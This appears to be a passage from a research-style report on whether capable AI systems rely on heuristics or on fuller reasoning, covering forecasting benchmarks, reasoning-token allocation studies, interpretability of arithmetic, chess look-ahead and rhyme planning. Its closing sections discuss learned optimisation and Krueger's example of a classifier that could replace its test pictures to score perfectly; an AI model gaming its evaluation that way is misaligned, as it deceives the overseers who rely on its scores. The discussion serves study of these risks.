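| 40 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Ignoring the cue is better than trusting the estimate with two examples, but ten times worse with 40. Simple rules therefore tend to do better when data are scarce, and they lose that advantage as data accumulate unless their assumptions are almost exactly right.

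Shrinking the estimate beats both alternatives in every row. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) found the same pattern in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*. They proved that take-the-best and tallying are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors, which no amount of data can overturn. Ordinary regression is the opposite extreme, and methods in between performed best in all their simulations. They conclude that giving weak information less weight is better than ignoring it, and that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions suit the environment.

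The comparison leaves out the time and energy that computing takes. Choosing how far to shrink an estimate also takes knowledge, which the third person in the example was given. A heuristic can still be the best choice when computing is slow or when nobody knows how much to trust the data. But a system with plenty of data and fast hardware has less reason to use one, so less-is-more effects are weak evidence that highly capable systems will stay simple.

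### AI forecasters and the best humans

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, measures how accurately AI systems assign probabilities to events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI notes that models therefore can't have seen the answers in training. Some of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the rest come from databases, such as records of share prices. ForecastBench uses a Brier scale on which always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, half the figure on the Good Judgment Project's scale.

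In 2025 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101, where lower is better. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put superforecasters 0.017 ahead of the leading models. It gave a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20, run in October 2025, a score of 0.102 after adjusting for question difficulty. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported that a system combining language models with a search tool matched superforecasters. But the test used questions whose answers were already known, and a search tool can let answers leak into such a test.

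By July 2026 the institute thought that several systems had caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41). Neither did systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values of about 0.15. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

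The human scores dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that these forecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally do better in teams. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute also lists the age of the human scores among its caveats.

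Good Judgment also suspected that some systems were copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) analysed the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 had done worse than the price. None had reliably beaten it after a correction for the number of tests, and the superforecasters hadn't beaten it either.

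Each season, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions, so the comparison doesn't rely on old human scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the ten best bots against ten professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
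| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals each still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding the weaker forecasters made the predictions much worse.

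In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes tournaments like this as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he attributes the AIs' success mainly to thorough research. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, and AI forecasters need that shortcut less.

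### How much room is left?

AI could match the best human forecasters and still fall short of the limit of what anyone can predict. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, considers Daniel Reeves's argument that the limit may be close. Reeves and his colleagues found in 2010 that prediction markets on sports and film revenues were only 3 to 6 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models. Perhaps most of the remaining error was due to chance.

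Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make matches hard to predict, for example by limiting what rich teams can spend on players. In the sports data, markets beat a policy of always guessing 50 per cent by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals beat that policy by 0.13 points. Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 per cent.

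He also makes rough projections on a scale where professional superforecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. AI would reach 56 if it improved on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, and 65 if its lead matched the one that an elite team claims over ordinary superforecasters. These figures assume that the next advance will be about as large as an earlier one, so they illustrate what is possible but don't measure the limit.

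Forecasts about AI still contain large errors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened and adjust slightly. This heuristic works well in most fields but may fail when a field is changing unusually fast.

### Forecasting an outcome and shaping it

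These contests measure how accurately someone predicts events that other people control. An agent that wants to change the world has to know what would happen if it acted differently. In Alexander's example, voters throw out a government because the economy is already bad, and the economy stays bad under its successor. A forecaster could predict this correctly without knowing whether the new government did any harm.

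Alexander reports that the AIs of about 2025 did significantly worse on conditional questions, about what would happen if some other event occurred, than on ordinary ones in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy computer game, to test predictions about causes. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

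But an agent can have a great deal of power without forecasting far ahead. If errors double every two days, someone who measures and corrects her course every day never lets an error grow by more than about 41 per cent. A sailor can cross an ocean this way without a three-week weather forecast. An agent can also make its surroundings easier to predict. For example, a farmer who can't tell when the next frost will come can build a greenhouse. So an agent that can't get better forecasts may have more reason to control whatever could affect an outcome it wants to be sure of.

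## Do current models spend reasoning where it pays?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can measure its length and check whether it helped. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models usually reason longer about harder questions, but that they often continue after reasoning has stopped helping and rarely weigh one question against another when deciding how much to reason.

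Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question. Researchers usually measure it in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to use more of it. A system can produce several answers in parallel and compare them, improve one answer in successive steps, or let the model adjust the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the task.

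### Where the pressure comes from

Long reasoning raises the provider's computing bill and keeps the user waiting, as *Stop Spinning Wheels* (Wei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out. Developers can make both burdens count in training by penalising long answers, and several research groups have done this.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price on the market, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For a fixed score on tests of science and mathematics, the price of a full run fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Programming showed a similar but less certain trend. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition explain part of the fall, and better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence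 Explosion* (2026) gives the factor for algorithms as 3.22, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending per run.

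Cheaper computing makes it rational to have models reason for longer, but it doesn't by itself explain a growing bill. Suppose accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues assume for questions that models haven't yet mastered. If *x* units of compute are worth *a* ln(*x*) and each unit has price *p*, the best amount to buy is *x* = *a*/*p*, and the total bill, *px*, is always *a*. If the price falls tenfold, the best amount of compute rises tenfold and the bill stays the same. A rising bill therefore suggests that buyers or developers now put a higher value on the last few correct answers, or that newer models gain more from each extra unit of compute.

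### Rationing a shared budget

A lower price per token does not mean that a model uses its tokens well. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) tested this with exams. Each exam gave a model 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems at once, showed how many points each was worth, and set one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The model could skip problems, reorder them or return to them later. The seven models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

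The models mostly started with question 1 and worked down the page, whereas a student who is short of time looks for the questions that offer the most points for the least work. The correlation between a question's position and the order in which models worked on it was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The next table shows how the number of tokens spent on a question correlated with its features.

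| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| More points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Models spent more tokens on harder questions, but less reliably as the exam got longer and the token budget got tighter. Fan and colleagues infer that a model reacts to difficulty once it is working on a question instead of planning for it. The number of points a question was worth had almost no effect on how many tokens models spent on it.

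They also let each model try every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, to estimate how many points per token each question offered. In ten-question exams with randomly assigned points, models chose the best questions to work on no more often than chance would predict. Models spent about 32 per cent of their reasoning tokens on questions they had answered wrongly even with the large budget.

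The simplest alternative is to give every question an equal share of the tokens. When models chose their own allocation, they scored 2.6 points higher than with equal shares on five-question exams, 0.4 lower on ten-question exams and 5.0 lower on twenty-question exams, where all seven models did worse with their own allocation. Part of the gap may come from confusion between questions rather than poor allocation, since the equal-share runs presented one question at a time.

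An unhelpful question order had a larger effect than this. In one version, easy questions were worth the most, and the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the exam began with the hard, low-value questions than when it began with the easy ones. The models could have changed the order but mostly didn't.

Telling the models to plan their budget helped them get further. On twenty-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54 per cent of the questions, up from 40 per cent. They spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions worth more. In a smaller test on computer code, four of the models also tended to work in order.

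### People and models on hard puzzles

Allocating reasoning well also means knowing when to give up. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed published records of people and six reasoning models attempting the same problems. The models, all open-weight (anyone can download and run them), were DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

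The main test was H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver edits a coloured grid. The models tended to reason at greater length on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People took about 27 per cent longer when they succeeded than when they failed, whereas the models' reasoning was about 26 per cent longer when they failed.

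Some people gave up quickly and others failed after a lot of work. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts, the typical person made 16 edits to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than their successful attempts of the same length.

A second test, about everyday physical and social situations, gave a similar result. A third, about relations between items, was less clear. Wang's separate analyses found that people and models both took longer on questions they got right than on those they got wrong, but a joint analysis still found a difference between the two groups. Each model made only five to eight mistakes on that test, too few for a firm conclusion.

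The models' persistence might still be sensible. A doctor orders the most tests for the patients who are hardest to diagnose, so her longest investigations often fail to find an answer, even if every test was worth doing. Wang makes a similar point and proposes assigning token budgets at random to see whether larger ones produce more correct answers. The existing data can't show this, because each model tried each puzzle only once and the pooled data compare different models. Still, the four models with the most data failed on 80 to 95 per cent of the H-ARC puzzles that Wang could score. At that rate, a solver who had to pay for the tokens would have a strong reason to give up sooner.

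### Choosing a method that suits the problem

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. Their task resembles working out which two switches from a row control a lamp. The solver knows the rule, for example that the lamp lights only if both switches are on, and sees which switches were on in each trial and whether the lamp lit. The researchers gave 3,000 such problems, each with the equivalent of 3 to 16 switches, to DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-Next-80B.

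One method is to check each pair of switches against all the trials. With 3 switches there are 3 pairs to check, but with 16 there are 120. Another method is to go through the trials and cross out every pair that a trial contradicts. The models mostly checked pairs when there were few switches and moved towards crossing out as the number grew. Hu and colleagues conclude that efficient use of limited resources can emerge without an explicit reward for saving computation.

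The data don't fully support this conclusion. The researchers report the total length of the answers, so we can't tell how much text a change of method saved. They used another language model, Kimi-K2, to identify the methods, and it agreed with human labels in 86 per cent of test cases. The number of switches and trials explained only a modest part of the variation in method.

Hu and colleagues' explanation for one exception is also doubtful. When the lamp lit if exactly one of the two switches was on, the Qwen models almost always checked pairs. They suggest that crossing out is inefficient here because a single trial rules out little. But if each switch is on at random half the time, a trial rules out about 50 per cent of the wrong pairs under this rule and only 37.5 per cent under the "both on" rule. Crossing out is harder here mainly because the solver must keep track of individual pairs,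 whereas under the "both on" rule a lit lamp lets it discard every switch that was off. The models may therefore have avoided crossing out because it was too hard, which would not require weighing effort against accuracy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the reasoning may reflect limits on what a model can keep track of.

### Can the three results be compared?

Fan and colleagues counted tokens per question under a shared limit. Wang compared the lengths of successful and failed attempts without a shared limit, using tokens for models and seconds for people. Hu and colleagues classified methods and counted characters. Their effect sizes are therefore not comparable, and none measured effort in money or energy.

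The three studies differ in their conclusions, but all found that models produce more reasoning when a problem is harder. Hu and colleagues call this adaptation resource-rational, but the value of computation also depends on what else the tokens could be used for. Only the exams gave the models a clear alternative use for their tokens, and the models allocated them badly. None of the studies tested the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the best commercial systems of late 2026 may do better.

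### When further reasoning stops helping

Even with a single question, more reasoning eventually brings little benefit. *s1* (2025), an early study of longer reasoning, reported that accuracy gains flatten out as the number of tokens grows. Wei and colleagues looked for the point where this happens, which they call the reasoning completion point, by cutting off a model's reasoning at different lengths and making it answer. Very short reasoning gave poor answers. With somewhat more reasoning, accuracy improved, but the model made up for missing steps by writing a longer final answer. Past the completion point, more reasoning barely changed the answer's length or accuracy.

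After that point, the models mostly repeated themselves. On one problem, Qwen3 guessed "perhaps 24", then reconsidered 16 times and arrived at the same guess each time. Qwen3-32B went into endless loops on about 7 per cent of the problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

A model finishes its reasoning by writing a special marker. Wei and colleagues devised a rule that checks the model's predictions after each sentence and ends the reasoning if the marker is among the five most likely next tokens or has ranked high for several sentences. They compared this rule with full reasoning and with a fixed length limit on two years of AIME problems and GPQA Diamond. The table gives average tokens per question and average accuracy.

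| Model | Full reasoning | Fixed limit | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14,259 tokens, 65.2% | 8,702 tokens, 56.7% | 8,052 tokens, 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12,591 tokens, 70.0% | 7,817 tokens, 57.8% | 7,498 tokens, 69.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12,472 tokens, 74.4% | 9,490 tokens, 68.3% | 9,457 tokens, 75.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12,197 tokens, 72.4% | 8,660 tokens, 66.5% | 8,592 tokens, 73.4% |

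The fixed limit and the stopping rule used about the same number of tokens, but the fixed limit was 7 to 11 points less accurate. Methods with similar average lengths can therefore allocate tokens very differently. The accuracy differences between the stopping rule and full reasoning are too small to mean much, since each AIME set contains only 30 problems, but they suggest that a quarter to nearly half of full reasoning's tokens added almost nothing.

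Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits they had, but added irrelevant statements about probabilities. The correct answer was always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning got longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code instead of probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent.

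With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on its shortest answers to 30 per cent on its longest. The model chose the length of its answers, so confusion may have caused the long answers rather than the reverse. Claude Opus 4 provides stronger evidence that length does harm, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning. OpenAI's o3 was more stable in the version with probabilities, and in the version with code it improved when they asked it to reason more.

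In their reasoning, the models try to use every piece of information in the question. In a separate grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led some models to abandon sensible starting assumptions for plausible but irrelevant cues, and giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this. These artificial questions were designed to expose the problem. On ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, the same researchers found that accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

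### Teaching a model when to stop

If models don't weigh the cost of thought by themselves, training might teach them to. According to Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, De Sabbata and colleagues adapted the value of computation for this purpose in 2024. Their method, rational metareasoning, rewards a model for each chain of reasoning by

reward = increase in the log-probability of the correct answer − price per token × number of tokens

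The first term is large if the model would probably have got the answer wrong without the reasoning. Models trained this way learned to write short chains of reasoning for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems.

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a smaller model, the controller, to supervise it. The reasoning model starts on a problem and pauses at the end of a paragraph. The controller reads everything written so far and picks one of four actions: let the reasoning continue, ask for more concise reasoning, ask to skip to the necessary steps, or ask for a conclusion. For every action except the first, the system adds a short instruction to the text. The reasoning model then resumes, and the cycle repeats until it gives an answer.

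The controller learns by trial and error. For each training problem, the researchers generate several runs and score each one:

- correct answer: 1 + 0.5 × *e*
- wrong answer: −1

Here *e* compares a correct run's length with that of the other correct runs on the same problem. It is 1 for the shortest run and 0 for the longest, and falls linearly with length in between. Suppose three runs are correct, with 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and a fourth is wrong. Their scores are 1.5, 1.25, 1 and −1, which average about 0.69. The three correct runs score above this average, so training makes the controller's choices in them more likely, with the largest increase for the shortest run. It makes the choices in the wrong run, which scores below the average, less likely.

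Wen and colleagues trained the controller with only the first reasoning model in the table below, then used it with others. Each average covers four mathematics and science benchmarks, but the set of four differs between the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% |
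| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% |

The savings figures exclude the controller's own computation, though Wen and colleagues report that total response time also fell. Some of the accuracy gains are based on very few questions. For example, the first model's rise from 50.0 to 56.7 per cent on AIME 2024 is equivalent to two more correct answers.

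The MetaCtrl controller let reasoning continue in 66 per cent of its decisions on the easiest problems in the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark and in 77 per cent on the hardest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, a more capable general model, was a worse controller. It saved more tokens than MetaCtrl on MATH-500, but accuracy fell from 85.2 to 76.4 per cent, while MetaCtrl raised it to 88.0.

The result also depends heavily on how strongly the training rewards brevity. When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus for short answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7 to 30.7 per cent. Training a model to use fewer tokens can therefore either improve how it allocates its reasoning or just make its answers shorter and worse, depending on how large a bonus the developers choose.

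MetaCtrl's reward also does little to discourage effort on questions the model can't solve. A wrong answer scores −1 however many tokens it used, so the controller gains nothing by giving up early. Yet in the exams that Fan and colleagues set, about a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions the models couldn't solve. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward does penalize failed reasoning. It applies the same penalty per token to every question, so it could also guide how a model divides its reasoning between questions. A model that followed it perfectly would stop on each question once the next token gained less than the penalty, and so would reason most where reasoning helped most. The penalty would still have to match the total token limit, and the reward would have to count some questions as worth more than others. Fan and colleagues mention one project, *ROI-Reasoning*, that trains models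 to solve or skip questions under a shared limit, although the models still have to take the questions in a fixed order.

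## Do more capable systems outgrow heuristics?

The length of a model's reasoning shows how much it computes, but not which procedure it follows. A model could add two numbers by a general method, such as column addition, or by many narrow rules that together produce the answer. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can sometimes tell which it uses. Since 2024 they have found networks that use narrow rules, networks that look ahead, and some that do both.

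### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how the language models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

A language model consists of layers, each containing thousands of neurons, simple units that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce the right answers. The researchers could match 91 per cent of these neurons to a rule that a person could recognise. One neuron responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron made 158 slightly more likely,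 and together they made it the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

To check that the rules caused the answers, they switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other sums. It didn't fall further because several rules support each answer. Pythia's developers had published snapshots of the model from different stages of its training, and the researchers searched these for an earlier method that the rules had replaced but found none. The rules already accounted for most of the model's accuracy in the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic, and further training added more of them.

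These models treat each number up to a certain size as a single token, so they can't easily work digit by digit as people do on paper. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) reported something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two procedures in parallel. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. Neither procedure gives the answer alone, but together they are exact whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

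The model also used the rule about 6 and 9 well outside arithmetic exercises, for example to help complete a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the year of publication depends on the year the journal was founded. A narrow rule can therefore be useful in many situations, as long as other parts of the network detect when it applies.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a good test of whether networks learn anything more general than heuristics, because researchers know what looking ahead should involve. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search through future positions. The researchers removed the search and kept the network, which takes one position as input and gives a probability for each legal move. Any looking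 ahead had to happen in a single pass through the network's 15 layers.

The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White checkmates with a rook. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied one piece of internal activity from the altered run into the original. If this changed the network's choice of move, the copied activity must have mattered.

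Changing the network's activity for the square where the third move would land, such as the rook's square, reduced the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. A simple program that read the network's activity could also predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles where the network was likely to look ahead, and they don't claim that it does so in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this varies greatly between positions.

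The network can find a good move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the right move after an earlier layer but did not choose it in the final output. The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. In 97 per cent, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the one it chose.

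The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the later layers. When they altered the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

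Playing safe is usually sensible, and the later layers make the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the complete network was rated 2,268 and the version without the last layer 1,670. The complete network is stronger even though a rule of thumb sometimes overrules a correct calculation in it.

### Planning in language models

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for planning in rhyming verse. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Activity representing the words "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the earlier words to fit. In a sample of 25 other poems, they inserted activity for an unrelated word, and the line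 ended with that word 70 per cent of the time.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found evidence that the model planned words ahead in only about half of the poems studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method missed some plans. The method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The model also used shortcuts alongside longer reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it worked out Texas and then Austin, while also using a shortcut that skipped Texas.

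Three 2026 studies of open-weight models reached different conclusions. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, January) called this kind of planning universal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, April) found that it was patchy and grew with model size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May) found only one model that moved its rhyme information to the line break and used it there.

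| Study | Models | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, 1 to 32 billion | Can a change at the end of the first line alter the rhyme in the second? | Yes, across the models |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Does a planned word also shape the words before it? | Sometimes in short phrases, rarely in couplets |
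| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion | Does the model use rhyme information stored at the line break? | Only Gemma-3-27B |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it chooses earlier words to fit a later word it has already selected. For example, when describing someone who handles financial records, the model must choose "an" to fit "accountant" before writing it. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In couplets, the Qwen models mostly began the second line without a plan and retrieved the rhyming sound near the end. The researchers could switch the larger models to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words leading up to it fitted the new rhyme no better than the original words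 did.

Maar and colleagues used a less demanding test. They removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish the second line. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. The wording of a line can make a rhyme slightly more likely in this way even if the model did not plan the whole line.

Size doesn't explain everything either. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B, yet Ma and Rui found that Llama kept going back to the last word of the first line for the rhyme. In Gemma, replacing the activity at the line break switched the rhyme 63 per cent of the time, though this figure is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

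Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they run out of simpler ways to reduce their errors. In the first phase of training, a model predicts each word of an existing text and always sees the correct earlier words, so wrongly predicting "a" instead of "an" doesn't affect its next prediction. Training on the model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because the model would have to continue from its mistakes. None of the three studies examined the largest commercial models, so they can't show how far planning has developed in those models.

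### Search compressed into a fast response

A fast response can also draw on the results of extensive earlier search. Amortisation means doing heavy computation in advance so that later decisions need less. A taxi driver who has spent years studying a city's streets no longer needs to compare routes on a map.

During training, Leela plays games against itself and searches through many continuations before each move. Its network learns to predict how much of the search went to each possible move. After training, the network can approximate the result of a search in one pass. It is a heuristic, but an enormous amount of optimisation went into its guesses.

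Whether this saves computation depends on how often the system will use the result:

number of uses needed = computation spent on training / (computation per search − computation per fast response)

Suppose training takes 1 million units of computation, a search takes 100 and a fast response takes 1. Training saves computation overall after about 10,100 decisions. Learning fast responses is therefore efficient for situations that come up constantly, while rare ones are better handled by a new search. A capable system that handles millions of similar requests could end up using heuristics for most of them.

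The two methods also improve each other. Leela's search uses the network to choose which moves to examine first, and the results of the search are then used to train a better network.

However, the compression loses some correct moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles where the network had dropped the right move, an average of 93.1 per cent of the search went to that move. Training would have taught the network the right answer if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. The network applied a preference that works in ordinary games to positions where that preference fails. With enough search during play, the complete program recovers the right moves.

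Something similar happens with language models that reason in writing. Sandmann and colleagues describe this reasoning as a search through possible chains of thought. Training then reinforces the chains that lead to correct answers. When such a model answers instantly, its speed doesn't show how much search went into the answer during training.

### When does training produce a searcher?

Leela's developers gave it a search procedure. In learned optimisation, a trained model searches for actions that serve some objective, although nobody wrote the search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) examines when training would favour such a model over one that stores heuristics. Part of the answer is that penalising long programs favours search, while penalising running time favours stored heuristics.

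A delivery company with 1,000 addresses shows why. It could store the best route from every address to every other, which makes 999,000 routes. Or it could store a map and a short route-finding program, which might take up as much space as 5,000 routes. Looking up a stored route takes one step, while finding one on the map might take 2,000. Suppose that both methods always give the right route, and that training selects the method with the lowest score:

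score = errors + *a* × program length + *b* × running time

If only *a* is positive, route-finding wins because it is much shorter, and if only *b* is positive, the stored table wins because it is much faster. When both penalties apply, the table wins only if one step of running time counts about 500 times as much as the space for one route. Variety also favors route-finding, because when a new street opens, the company only has to update its map, whereas many of the stored routes may be out of date.

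*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019) gives a short version of the argument, which Krueger thinks is broadly correct. The simplest way to solve a complex enough task may be to set up a process that pursues goals and have it solve the task. Training searches for solutions with only weak guidance, so it may find the simplest one most easily.

The evidence from inside networks is less clear. Llama3-8B learned a large set of rules for addition, although a short general procedure exists. The limit on running time may explain this, because the model had to answer in one pass through its layers and column addition needs more steps for longer numbers. Written reasoning lets a model take many passes before it answers, so training with it may favour search more than the conditions in the 2024 experiments did. Leela's network learned to look ahead even within a single pass, but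 representing a few future moves may not amount to a general search for whatever serves an objective.

### The convergent rationality thesis

Training could replace a system's heuristics with something more general, but a system that can examine and modify itself might also remove them on its own. Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, uses the name "convergent rationality" for the idea that AI systems become more rational without limit as they become more capable. By "rational" he means, roughly, choosing actions for their consequences. He doesn't think anyone has stated the thesis precisely enough to accept or reject it.

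Krueger's example is a program that learns to label pictures as accurately as possible. Some pictures are ambiguous, so better labelling alone can't make it perfect. It could reach 100 per cent if it replaced the test pictures with ones that all had the same label. A system that chose actions purely for their effect on its accuracy would do this if it could. In his experience, ordinary learning programs don't, even when they have the opportunity. On a strong version of the thesis, they would start to with enough capacity and training pressure.

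The case for the thesis relies on what an agent would do if it could design its successor. One commenter on Krueger's post imagines an otherwise rational agent whose designers made it permanently certain that 51 (3 times 17) is prime. The agent can't correct this belief, but it has no reason to build it into its successor, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover such a simple fact. The successor does the division and gets the right answer, so a flaw can disappear without the agent ever recognising it.

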